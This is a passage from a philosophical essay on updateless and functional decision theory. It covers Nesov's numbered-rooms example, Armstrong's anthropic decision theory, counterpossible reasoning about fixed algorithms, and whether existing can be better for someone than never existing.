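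Selecting a policy is also not enough by itself. In a second version of the story, the researcher works from a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can change itself before the researcher decides. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent who chooses among policies, but counts only what each policy would *cause*, still pays, because it treats the researcher's reasoning from the old code as independent of its own choice. A grandfather's forecast raises the same difficulty. To get the updateless answer, the grandchild has to assume the policy he is considering in his grandfather's calculation as well as in his own future. FDT has him do this too, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also compares whole policies.

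### Five numbered rooms

In Nesov's other example, an agent's policy determines how many instances of it exist, from none to three. Five rooms are numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, and each may hold a copy of the agent. Every copy writes an integer on a blackboard. The copies are identical and can't see the room numbers, so they all write the same integer. The occupied rooms are those whose numbers are within 1 of that integer. If the copies would write 7, all five rooms are empty.

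Nesov attaches no payoffs to the rooms. For illustration, suppose that each occupant receives the integer in dollars, that the agent wants to maximize the total, and that an infallible predictor decides which rooms to fill. A policy here is a single integer.

| Integer written | Rooms with an occupant | Each occupant receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | $1 | $2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | $2 | $6 |
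| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | $3 | $9 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | $4 | $12 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | $5 | $10 |
| 6 | 5 | $6 | $6 |
| 7 | None | – | $0 |

The algorithm writes 4. Going from 4 to 5 would give two occupants an extra dollar each, but the person in room 3 would never have existed and her $4 would be lost.

The copies might reason as the two-boxers did about Prometheus: "I am here, whichever room this is, and nothing I write will change that. I get more money for writing 5 than 4, and more for 6 than 5." This argument always favors a larger number, so an algorithm that follows it will settle on 7, or 7,000, and every room will be empty. Nobody ever receives a dollar by reasoning this way, even though the argument seems sound to each person considering it.

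We can write the example as a short world program, in which `forecast()` works out in advance what `agent()` will return:

```
total = 0
for room in [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]:
    if abs(room - forecast()) <= 1:
        total = total + agent()
```

If the algorithm returns 4, the last line runs three times and the total is 12. If it returns 7, the last line never runs, and the program ends normally with a total of zero.

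The answer changes if the predictor is fallible and the prize has no limit. Suppose that one time in 100 she fills all five rooms by mistake, whatever the algorithm would write. Writing 4 is then worth 0.99 × $12 + 0.01 × $20, or $12.08. An integer *n* of 7 or more pays only when she makes a mistake, so it is worth 0.01 × 5*n* dollars, which exceeds $12.08 once *n* reaches 242. If the predictor would pay any amount, an updateless agent should write an enormous number and accept that it will almost certainly never exist. The procedure has no built-in preference for having instances, and it selected 4 in the first version because writing 4 paid more in total.

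Nesov puts the numbers on the outside of the rooms so that the occupants can't see them. If they could, a policy would have to give an integer for each of five possible observations. The best policy would be to write one more than the number on the wall. All five rooms would then have an occupant, and the total would be $2 + $3 + $4 + $5 + $6 = $20.

In that version, it would be enough to find the best integer for each room separately. Sometimes, though, an agent has to consider all its possible observations together. Suppose two instances of an algorithm receive the inputs 1 and 2, and both earn money only if one answers A and the other answers B. In Dai's original theory, now known as UDT1, each instance picks the best output for its own input. The instance with input 1 can't settle on A or B this way, because the better answer depends on what the other instance answers. As McAllister explains,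 the revised version, UDT1.1, first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "A on 1 and B on 2," and then looks up the answer for the input received. The five steps above follow the revised version, which would matter whenever one instance's action affects whether an instance with a different observation exists.

### Two ways of being indifferent to non-existence

Nesov's proposal needs only a procedure that doesn't presuppose that any instance exists, so that it can evaluate a world with none. We might call an agent that uses this procedure indifferent to whether it exists, but the agent can still value existing to any degree, and U(w, π) will include that preference.

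In the rooms example, let V again be the value of existing apart from the money, counted once for each occupant. An agent with V = 0 doesn't mind never existing, but it still writes 4, because empty rooms earn nothing. If V is $10, the totals for writing 3, 4 and 5 become $39, $42 and $30, so the best answer is again 4. Now suppose being in a room is unpleasant, so that V is −$5. Writing 4 would create three people who are each $1 worse off than if they had never existed. The best integer is then 6, which creates one person who is $1 better off. At V = −$7, every policy that creates someone has a negative total, so the agent does best by writing 7 and having no instances.

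The same five steps produced all of these answers. An agent can follow them whether it is terrified of never having existed or would prefer that.

The procedure requires the empty world to have a value that the agent can compare with the others. A person who thinks that never existing is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as existing cannot assign it such a value. She disagrees about what existing is worth, but she could accept the rest of the procedure.

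### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar method from a different problem. *Anthropic* reasoning accounts for the fact that we can only observe worlds in which we exist. His *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) begins with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is. "Halfers" say she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. In the *incubator* version, there is no Beauty on Sunday, and the coin toss determines whether a machine creates one person or two.

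Armstrong leaves the dispute about probabilities unresolved and asks what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, somebody offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. He works out the best buying policy by giving heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. These are what he calls non-anthropic probabilities, the ones an outsider would give without using her own existence as evidence.

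If Beauty wants the largest total for all her copies, she counts a loss of £*x* on heads, when one copy buys at price £*x*, and a gain of £(1 − *x*) for each of the two copies that buy on tails. Her expected total is ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*), or 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she wants the highest average for the copies that exist, the two gains on tails count only once. Her expected average is then ½ − *x*, so she should buy below £1/2. These are the prices we would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but Armstrong gets both from the same probabilities by changing only what Beauty values.

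Like Nesov's proposal, Armstrong's theory assigns no probability to the agent being one instance or another. He describes it as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. It also extends to agents who aren't identical. These agents look for a link between their decisions that comes true if they all believe it, such as "we will all choose alike below this price." Each then maximizes expected utility on the assumption that the link holds.

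The choice between totals and averages matters in Nesov's rooms too. An agent maximizing the average payoff per occupant would write 6, since the one person in room 5 would get $6 (counting the average as zero when all five rooms are empty). Choosing as an algorithm doesn't settle whether to write 4 or 6. That also depends on how the algorithm values a world with three people compared with a world with one.

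Selfish agents face the same question. Armstrong distinguishes a Beauty who cares only about one particular body from one who cares about whichever copy exists. If the coin lands heads and the machine creates someone else, the first gives that world a value of zero, while the second counts the other copy's loss as her own. The first should pay up to £2/3 and the second up to £1/2. Armstrong suspects that selfishness has no stable definition in such cases. He also doubts that we can extend the veil of ignorance, where we choose as if we didn't know who we would turn out to be, to not knowing whether we exist. His doubt applies equally to an agent who evaluates policies from before her creation.

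In the original problem, Beauty can make a plan on Sunday, but the people in the incubator have no earlier self to plan for them. Armstrong argues that this makes no difference if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. He thinks a newly woken Beauty would not pay to recover her memories from before the experiment just to help her decide. If that is right, the people Prometheus creates don't need to have made a commitment to act as if they had.

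Armstrong's principle fits the incubator better than it fits Prometheus. We can add an earlier Beauty to the incubator without changing what any copy stands to gain or lose. But giving one of Prometheus's people an earlier self changes the bad outcome for her from never existing to ceasing to exist. Anyone who thinks those outcomes differ in value can accept the principle and deny that it applies to her.

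In Sleeping Beauty, the coin alone determines how many copies there are, and the policy affects only what they gain or lose, so a debate about probabilities can sometimes lead to the right plan. Conitzer (2017) shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that in "additive" games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes the payout she would have expected beforehand, while a halfer sometimes does not. He warns that outside such games, a strange choice may have nothing to do with the agent's beliefs. In Nesov's rooms, changing the probabilities wouldn't help, because a copy who treats her existence as fixed will prefer a larger integer whether she thinks she is probably in room 3 or in room 5.

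### Does the agent have to be the algorithm?

One critic of this view, also writing on LessWrong, argued that an agent is an actual *implementation* of a decision algorithm, and that some algorithms are never run. Another commenter replied that a decision algorithm can care only about what its own reasoning can access, which excludes the fact that a particular world is actual. They didn't reach agreement, but the critic offered only a different account of what an updateless agent is, and said that it left the formal theory unchanged.

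The two questions are distinct. Anyone can work out that writing 4 gives the highest total across the rooms, whatever she believes about her own identity, but that belief may affect whether she sees a reason to write it. The $12 total is her own payoff if she is the algorithm, but mostly other people's money if she is the person in room 4. In that case, she might wonder why she should pass up a larger number for the sake of the person in room 3.

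Soares takes a position between these two in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*. He describes himself as a longer calculation than the algorithm he follows, and says that the algorithm controlled the past and he did not. He adds that he still can't choose anything other than what the algorithm selects. On this view, the person in room 4 isn't the algorithm, but she can't depart from it and write a 7 while the forecast remains a 4.

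Nesov himself points out a limitation of identifying with the algorithm. An algorithm controls only the places where something runs it or predicts it. If the grandchild's reasoning is too long for his grandfather to follow in the time he has, the grandfather's decision about having children will no longer depend on its conclusion. If the grandchild sets aside too much of what he knows, his policy will have to cover so many possible situations that no instance can finish working it out. The algorithm therefore has to disregard enough of what the grandchild knows to take the childless grandfather into account, while remaining short enough for both of them to complete.

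## What is the sense of deciding in a situation that the decision rules out?

The updateless procedure depends on what the grandchild's algorithm would do on being born, even when doing it would prevent the birth. Suppose the grandfather always forecasts correctly and has children exactly when his grandchildren would leave the $1,000. A grandchild tempted to take both boxes has to ask what would happen if he did. But he knows that he was born and that only one-boxers are born, so he knows he won't take both. The supposition that he does therefore seems to describe no possible situation.

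Supposing that someone decides in a situation that the decision rules out produces a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If the grandchild takes both boxes, then by his grandfather's rule he was never born, although he was. An either-or statement needs only one true half, so because he was born, it is true that either he was born or box B contains a dragon. But he was also not born, so box B contains a dragon. The same steps would prove that the box contains a billion dollars, or a bomb. This reasoning can't help him choose, because it implies that taking both boxes is both better and worse than every alternative.

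Logicians call this the principle of explosion. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows how it can mislead a procedure for finding an agent's best action. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a proof, from a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, that some action leads to that outcome. In such a proof, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false.

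Suppose the agent is a program that always returns Low. The outcome would be 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Since the program provably doesn't return Med, there is a proof that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3. A procedure that checks Med before High will find this proof and report that Med is best.

The trouble in this example arises because the program is deterministic, so two of its three options can never happen, even though no predictor is involved. A deterministic grandchild has the same trouble even if his grandfather is a fallible predictor. Two-boxers can then exist, but a grandchild who will take one box still has to consider his algorithm taking two boxes, which it will never do.

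Soares and Fallenstein explain that the procedure does work when the agent it evaluates is the procedure itself. If the axioms proved that it won't take some action, they would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then have to take that action, contradicting the proof, or another that really leads to the best outcome. So no proof can rule out any of its options in advance unless it gets the best outcome. A grandchild with an infallible grandfather lacks this protection, because he can infer his choice from his birth without proving anything about his own code.

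### A response to an input that never arrives

An elevator's control program can include an instruction for what to do in a fire, even if the building never catches fire. A policy is a set of such instructions, one for each situation. The infallible grandfather checks the instruction for "I have been born and the boxes are in front of me," and if it is "take both," he stays childless. We never have to suppose that a grandchild exists and takes both boxes, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

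A reader of *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* similarly argued that even if people who would take both transparent boxes never see a full box in reality, the predictor can show a simulated full box to a simulation of them and observe the result. The reader added that this is easy to write as a pair of programs.

In another forum example, Omega cooks you only meals it predicts you will eat. If Omega is infallible and serves you a pudding you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it. It is still best to be someone who would refuse, because then Omega never serves you pudding. "You would not eat pudding" is then true of you even though you are never served any.

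When the boxes are transparent, we also have to say which input the predictor checks. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares four policies. Whatever they see, a one-boxer takes one box and a two-boxer takes both. A "conformist" takes one box if box B is full and both if it is empty, while a "rebel" does the opposite. The table shows what the predictor puts in box B.

| Policy | Predictor checks the response to a full box | Predictor checks the response to an empty box |
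|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Rebel | Nothing | $1,000,000 |

A predictor who had to forecast what the rebel actually does would always fail. If she fills box B, he takes both boxes, and if she leaves it empty, he takes only box B. The grandchild can't be a rebel, because an unfavorable forecast leaves nobody to respond to it. His table has only one entry, and the grandfather can correctly forecast whichever choice it contains. An infallible grandfather is therefore less problematic than an infallible predictor with transparent boxes.

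### How to suppose a policy

To compare policies, an agent also has to work out what is likely given each one. Abram Demski shows in *The Happy Dance Problem* that this is harder than it looks. He describes an agent with a 50 percent chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, which is embarrassing enough to cost it the equivalent of $100. Nobody else is predicting what it will do, so it shouldn't dance. But it expects that it would, giving a probability of 0.4 to getting the money and dancing, 0.1 to getting the money and not dancing, and 0.5 to getting nothing.

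To evaluate dancing, the agent might suppose that "if I get the money, I dance" is true, in the weak sense of "if" that caused trouble with Med. This rules out only getting the money and not dancing. The chance of getting the money becomes 0.4 out of 0.9, or about 44 percent, and dancing seems to be worth $400. If the agent instead supposes "if I get the money, I don't dance", the chance becomes 0.1 out of 0.6, or about 17 percent, and not dancing seems to be worth only $167. The agent concludes that it should dance, because refusing appears to make the money less likely.

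Demski, who credits the idea mainly to a colleague, proposes *observation counterfactuals* instead. These are statements about what the agent's code does on a given input, and they are true or false even in worlds where that input never arrives. The agent now also has to split the probability of no money between the two policies. If its policy has no connection with the money, it gives 0.4 to "no money, but I would have danced" and 0.1 to "no money, and I wouldn't have danced." The chance of money is then 50 percent under either policy. A policy of dancing is worth $450 and a policy of not dancing is worth $500, so the agent doesn't dance.

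With transparent boxes, the predictor examines the agent's code, so the policy and the money are correlated, and the same method favors taking one box. With an infallible grandfather, the correlation is perfect. The grandchild is born in the worlds where his algorithm would take one box, and isn't born in the worlds where it would take both. If the agent supposes that the algorithm would take both, only worlds where the grandchild isn't born remain, and the agent can value these like any others.

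Demski admits that it isn't clear where an agent's beliefs about such correlations come from. Dai commented that they should come from the predictor's calculation. Part of that calculation analyzes the agent's program, so its result ought to be correlated with the program's output. *Controlling Constant Programs* argues that an agent must work out these connections for itself, even when the problem statement supplies some of them. If the predictor uses a second program that gives the same answers as the agent's, an agent that looks only for calls to its own program will think it controls its action but not the forecast.

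Observation counterfactuals therefore handle the impossible *situation*, in which a two-boxer has been born, but not an impossible *output*. If a grandchild knew exactly what his algorithm returns when he is born, he could suppose a different entry in the table only by supposing a mathematical falsehood.

### The chooser inside the forecast

So far, the two-boxer whom the grandfather considers has been only an entry in a table. Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) suggests that this two-boxer may actually exist. If a predictor works out your choice by simulating you, the simulated person also sees a full box and deliberates about it. For all you know, you are that person. "I see the million and take both" then describes something that really happens in the simulation, and the real box B can be empty afterwards without contradiction.

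On this reading, even a follower of CDT has a reason to take only one transparent box, because the simulation's choice *causes* the predictor to fill the real box. Taking one box puts $1,000,000 in front of her real counterpart if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. If she cares equally about both people's money, she should take one box when the chance that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* likewise argues that even a small chance would be enough.

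Similarly, the grandchild might be his grandfather's working model of a grandchild. If so, the grandchild is wrong to think he has been born, and taking both boxes would prevent a real birth by ordinary causation.

This answer assumes that a reliable forecast requires a simulation of the whole person. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* defends the assumption with the example of someone who picks boxes at random in their head. Their choice would depend on so much of their brain's internal state that a predictor would probably have to simulate most of it to be reliable. But most people don't choose that way. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares imagines Omega's little sister Omicron, who can't work out what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily work out whether you would take one box. Her forecast need not contain anyone who has experiences. Similarly, a grandfather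 can predict that his grandchild will take one box because she is stubborn and reads decision theory, without creating a thinking grandchild in his head. The simulation argument then gives the real grandchild no reason to leave the $1,000.

It also assumes that a simulated agent would want to benefit her real counterpart. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* states this assumption and concedes that the theory may fail here. The concession matters more when existence is at stake. With transparent boxes, a simulated chooser can at least think of the money as going to someone just like her who already exists. A simulated grandchild would be giving up $1,000 so that somebody else could be born, and his own existence would end with the forecast either way.

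Drescher notes a further limit, which is that the argument needs you to be unable to tell whether you are the real one. If the real you simply assumes that you are real, the assumption is true, so nothing false follows from it. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz responds to an argument by the LessWrong user dxu, who holds that a blackmail victim in a thought experiment might be either real or hypothetical, and that whether she would pay determines which. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He adds that he sees what dxu probably means but has found no argument that it bears on rational choice.

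### Making an outcome inconsistent

FDT's defenders hold that an agent can have good reason to choose an act that makes her own situation impossible, whether or not she is a simulation. The motto for this view comes from *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The correspondent suspected that many problems involving perfect predictors are self-contradictory. Soares replied that any deterministic agent has to reason about impossibilities, since it considers several actions and will take only one. In his view, the purpose of writing a program that ranks its options and returns the best one is to make it contradictory for the program to return a worse one.

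Soares illustrates this with a cosmic ray. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital visit. We also stipulate that she knows she will take the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her. A follower of EDT reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been hit and was $900 worse off, so she takes the $1, which makes the stipulation true. The stipulation is false of a follower of CDT or FDT, who takes the $100 without being hit, so the story is consistent only for agents who choose badly in it.

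In his other example, an agent hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. The predictor then sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. If her policy is to pay, she gets the letter only when she has no termites, and if it is to refuse, she gets it only when she has them. Her policy determines when she gets the letter but doesn't affect whether she has termites.

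Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of termites. Refusing costs her $10,000 on average, which is the expected damage. Paying costs $10,990, because she also sends $1,000 in the 99 percent of cases where the house is sound. Once she has the letter, a follower of EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that the house is sound. A follower of FDT refuses. If the house were sound, her refusal would contradict the predictor's rule, so he never sends her a letter in that case. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked." Nobody can escape a situation by contradicting it, because contradictory situations never occur, but a predictor deciding whether to bring a situation about has to consider what she would do in it.

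She wants it to be impossible to get a letter when the house is sound, so she is willing to act in a way that contradicts that situation. The grandchild's interests are the reverse, because he wants to have been born. Taking both boxes would contradict his birth, and being someone who takes only one is inconsistent with his grandfather having stayed childless. Under the motto, he should therefore leave the $1,000, provided he ranks the childless world as worse.

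Soares's correspondent granted that FDT is best beforehand, but still thought that someone who cares only about how their own life goes from now on should do whatever is best given what they already know. Commenting on Schwarz's essay, a reader used the motto to defend FDT, arguing that if the predictors are infallible, nearly every case in which Schwarz says FDT does worse could never occur and so shouldn't count against the theory. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind. If the grandfather is fallible, a one-boxer who declines the extra $1,000 leaves with less than a two-boxer who was born because the grandfather predicted wrongly. In that case, the motto can mean only that good policies make bad outcomes unlikely, which the calculation before creation already showed.

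Another objection is to the word "making." If the world is deterministic, an outcome that never happens was inconsistent all along, so it is odd to say that anyone's decision ruled it out. *Decisions are not about changing the world* argues that when we seem to make a choice, we are really learning which of several possible worlds we live in, as a passenger learns about the landscape by looking out of a car. On this view, the grandchild would list the possible worlds and see that some contain a grandchild who takes one box and the others contain no grandchild. None contains a grandchild who takes both boxes, so he never has to suppose that he does. When he takes one box, he learns something about himself that was already true.

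The two views agree about every event in the story but differ over what use the agent has for options it won't take. In the discussion under the essay, its author denied proposing a decision theory and claimed only to observe which worlds have higher utility. That is enough for an onlooker, but the grandchild's reasoning helps determine which world is actual, and he can't finish reasoning by waiting to see what he concludes. Comparing worlds also requires a list of them. A commenter pointed out that "I am a one-boxer" and "I am a two-boxer" are both possible only for someone who hasn't worked out what his own code returns, and that nobody has a general method for listing the worlds that remain possible for such a person.

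### Supposing that a fixed algorithm returned something else

This problem arises directly in FDT because the agent supposes, for each option in turn, that her algorithm returns it. If the algorithm is a fixed mathematical function, all but one of these suppositions are impossible, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is. A conditional with an impossible antecedent is called a *counterpossible*, and FDT works only if some counterpossibles are true and others are false.

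On the standard account, all conditionals with impossible antecedents are true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are by nature mammals and presumably could not have been fish. The standard account makes both "if whales were fish, their behavior would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behavior would be just the same" true, although they sound like rival claims. It would also make both "if my algorithm took both boxes, I would never have been born" and "if my algorithm took both boxes, I would have been born and gained $1,000" true.

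People do seem able to tell some true counterpossibles from false ones. Soares and Fallenstein mention the conjecture that P = NP, roughly that every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. If it were true, much internet encryption would fail, and that conditional would still seem right to us after someone had proved the conjecture false. They tried to turn this ability into a procedure by drawing a diagram in which the agent's algorithm is a single point, with arrows to everything that depends on it. The agent would change the value at that point and follow the arrows to work out what else would change.

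They found no general way to draw the diagram. It would have to show that two programs in different languages are the same algorithm, and that an opponent who copies the agent 80 percent of the time partly depends on the agent. It would also have to cover programs that are correlated with the agent's without referring to it. Their other attempt was the proof search that went wrong over Med. They concluded that a satisfactory general method may not exist.

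Schwarz raises three worries about suppositions of this kind. First, mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work like that, then on the supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing, box B would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square, because anything follows from a contradiction.

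His second worry is that an agent who supposes that her algorithm returns something else will have degrees of belief that break the ordinary rules of probability. She is presumably still certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails what the algorithm really returns, so she rejects something that follows from facts she is certain of. It is then unclear what an expected utility calculated from her degrees of belief would mean.

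The third worry is whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns A in this problem may keep its answers to other problems fixed. The supposition is not about a particular time or place. Suppose that FDT actually returns B in this problem and C in a different one. If the agent may not keep C fixed when she supposes that FDT returns A here, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

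Alexander Kocurek favors CDT, but in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* he says he thinks the problem about probabilities is solvable. An agent who supposes a contradiction accepts "A and not A" in her own vocabulary. A theorist describing her can use a second "not" that always keeps its classical meaning, and can assign a probability of zero to A together with its classical negation. The theorist's probabilities then obey the ordinary rules.

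He also suggests that we understand counterpossibles by reinterpreting words. To evaluate one, we look for interpretations of our terms that make the "if" part true and check whether they also make the "then" part true. This would explain how we can know anything about impossible cases, since we are used to considering what words might have meant. It also blocks the explosion, because only some reinterpretations count as reasonable. But Kocurek says that context determines which ones do and offers no general rule, so the problem in a sense remains. Schwarz's question about the other decision problem becomes a question about how much to reinterpret, and the grandchild still has no guidance on what to do.

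### Supposing a different algorithm instead

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Some possible agents choose A and others don't, so this supposition doesn't require any mathematical truth to be false. He also denies Soares's claim that every decision theory reasons about impossibilities. Schwarz says that when a follower of CDT considers taking one box, she also imagines that her decision function returns one-boxing.

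Kocurek develops the same idea with a distinction from the philosophy of language. There are eight planets, and "the number of planets might have been seven" is true because there might have been fewer planets, even though the number eight could not have been seven. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can mean the particular function I actually use, or whatever function I use in the world under discussion. On the second meaning, my algorithm takes one box but might not have, because I might have had a different algorithm. Kocurek argues that this meaning is enough to give FDT's usual verdicts. Only an agent who is certain which function she uses, and certain that she would still use it if its output were different, needs the first meaning. Few people are in that position, though he allows that artificial agents with access to their own source code might be.

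This works well in Newcomb's problem, but the grandchild's case is harder. On Kocurek's second meaning, "my algorithm" picks out a function in each world where the agent exists, so it picks out nothing in worlds where the grandfather has no children. If the grandfather is infallible, no world contains a grandchild who uses a two-boxing algorithm. The supposition "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes" is no longer mathematically impossible, but the rules of the case still exclude it.

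Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* discusses a similar problem. In her example, you learn that you are a robot whose source code is A, but you still believe that you can take either of two actions. She rejects the idea that you should imagine A returning something it doesn't return. She thinks that nobody has given a good account of worlds where this happens, and that reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction.

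Her first alternative is to do without counterfactuals. Until you decide, you don't know what you will do, and you can ask what is guaranteed to follow if you take each action, without assuming anything about what would have happened otherwise. Some of the possibilities you consider may be inconsistent, but you can't detect this before choosing. A grandchild with an infallible grandfather can, because he can infer from his birth what he will do. For him, "if I take both, I gain $1,000" and "if I take both, I lose everything" are both guaranteed, for the same reason that Med seemed to pay 3.

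Taylor's second alternative is *policy-dependent source code*. If you took the other action, you would learn that your code had been B all along. Something earlier must also have been different, such as what the programmers wrote, and before that some random event or the initial conditions of the universe. The imagined world contains no contradiction, however far you reason about it.

One critic objected that such a world might be too different from ours to be a guide. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. A world in which its code turns right despite that experience might be a very odd one, where turning right yields 100. The robot would then turn right because doing so went well in an imaginary world. Taylor replied that it is odder still to imagine a perfect optimizer choosing the worse option. If the robot turns right,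 the natural conclusion is that it was never a perfect optimizer. She acknowledged that she had not worked the theory out, and expected it to have much in common with EDT, since both treat an act as evidence of what sort of agent one is.

For the grandchild, policy-dependent code gives a coherent history. If he took both boxes, his brain would have been different, his grandfather would have foreseen it, and there would have been no children. But the person who was supposed to take both boxes never exists in that history. To use it, he has to ask about "whatever grandchild my grandfather was considering" instead of about himself. That description still applies in a childless world, because the grandfather there also considered how a grandchild would choose. It is contingent whether the grandchild under consideration would take one box or both, and either answer gives a consistent history.

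The grandchild can therefore compare the two policies without contradicting himself, as long as he doesn't know exactly which function he runs. If he did know, he would again have to reason about counterpossibles. In making this comparison, he ranks a world where he exists against one where his grandfather thought about some possible grandchild and had none, so he needs a reason to count the second world as worse *for him*.

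## What is existing worth, and how much could a creator demand for it?

The grandchild might find that reason in his own preferences, but a decision theory won't supply it. The updateless procedure uses whatever value he assigns to the world where his grandfather stayed childless. So far, we have assigned zero to an unused blueprint and used V for how much better existing is than that. Neither UDT nor FDT determines how large V is, or even whether it is positive.

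One reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* listed "What utility do I assign to never having existed at all?" among the things that confused them. In the essay, HonoreDB rates the universe higher for having HonoreDB in it and suspects that most of us do the same. But people who agree could mean quite different things by this.

### Wanting a good world and wanting to be in it

An impartial agent ranks whole worlds by how well things go for everyone in them. She may well think her existence makes the world better, but only if nobody equally happy would have taken her place. Suppose Prometheus has room for a fixed number of embryos and replaces each blueprint he rejects with one for a one-boxer whose life will be just as good. If the impartial agent's algorithm takes one box, either she or her replacement gets a life worth V and $100. If it takes both, there is a 1 − p chance that Prometheus misjudges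 her and she gets $200; otherwise, her replacement gets $100. Since someone has a life worth V in either case, taking both is better by just the expected extra money, (1 − p) × $100, which is $1 if Prometheus is right 99 percent of the time.

One commenter on the essay similarly thought that a perfectly impartial mind wouldn't care about never having existed, because somebody else would presumably be alive and happy instead.

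An agent who wants *herself* to exist doesn't consider a replacement just as good, so the earlier calculation still applies to her, and the advantage of taking one box grows with V.

Other people care how their lives go if they exist, but have no view about whether they should exist. They average their payoffs over only the cases in which they exist, so they compare $100 with $200 and take both boxes, however accurate Prometheus is. In doing so they reject the updateless way of adding up outcomes, which someone with a low V accepts. Even someone with a V of zero counts an unused blueprint as a payoff of $0, which is worse than $100. No single value for the empty world would reproduce the choices of people who leave it out of their average, because they divide by the probability that they exist, which changes with the policy.

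A commenter trying to apply UDT reached the same answer by accident. They reasoned that taking both boxes gives $200 instead of $100 to every copy of them that faces the choice, while the copies Prometheus never made still won't exist. In an update, they noted that this reasoning could be flawed, because Prometheus might be creating people in other universes based on what this algorithm does here. The set of copies facing the choice would then depend on the policy, so the commenter thought it might be better to take one box after all.

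Some readers tried to make never existing easier to care about by supposing that there are many universes. A one-boxer would then exist in most of them and a two-boxer in only a few. But this replaces never existing with existing in fewer places. One reader granted the many universes and replied that they didn't care about existing less frequently. Another reader considered that they might be a simulation in Prometheus's forecast. They wouldn't mind if he turned it off and would get nothing out of being created in the real world, so they would still take both boxes. They advised anyone who would value being created to take one box.

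### Can existing be better for someone than never existing?

People can want things that don't benefit them, such as the survival of a forest they will never visit. Someone might likewise want to have existed without thinking that existing benefits her. V measures a benefit *to her* only if existing can be better for her than never existing, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert's "Comparing Existence and Non-Existence", in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), examines the dispute over whether existing can be better or worse for a person than not existing. *Comparativists*, who include Melinda Roberts and Nils Holtug, hold that a world where a person exists is better for her than one where she doesn't if her well-being is positive, worse if it is negative, and equally good if it is zero. *Anti-comparativists*,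 who include John Broome and Jan Narveson, hold that two worlds are incomparable for a person unless she exists in both. Both sides agree that if she exists in both, the one where she has more well-being is better for her.

Broome argues that if living were better for a person than never having lived, then never having lived would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for." Greaves and Cusbert reconstruct this as an argument with two premises. The first is that if world A can be better for someone than world B, it must be better for her whichever of the two is actual. The second is that nothing can be better for a person who doesn't exist. So one world can be better for her than the other only if she exists in both.

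Greaves and Cusbert reply that the second premise would also rule out comparisons that anti-comparativists accept. They imagine Connie, who doesn't exist but could have. Her well-being would be 20 in world A and 10 in world B. Everyone in the dispute wants to say that A is better for Connie than B, but the premise rules this out because Connie isn't actual. Greaves and Cusbert also think that if we accept the first premise, we should accept that such comparisons hold in every possible world or in none. In that case, the problem also affects actual people. For any person who might not have been born, there is a possible world without her, and by the second premise nothing is better for her there than anything else. So nothing could be better for her in our world either, and a long life would be no better for her than a miserable one.

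Greaves and Cusbert think that some things are true of people in worlds where those people don't exist. Tom can't see Mary unless he exists, but if he had never existed, he would not have seen her, and Ameena's house would have been free of him. It would be a poor objection to say that there would then have been no Tom for the house to be free of. They suspect that Broome's argument goes wrong in the same way.

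To explain how this could work, they propose that "A is better for Connie than B" compares two lives, meaning two ways things could go for her. The relation holds between the lives, so it can hold even if Connie doesn't exist. As an analogy, they describe a father who tells his daughter Inaaya that beans are good for her. He means roughly that her health would improve if she ate them, which can be true even if she never does.

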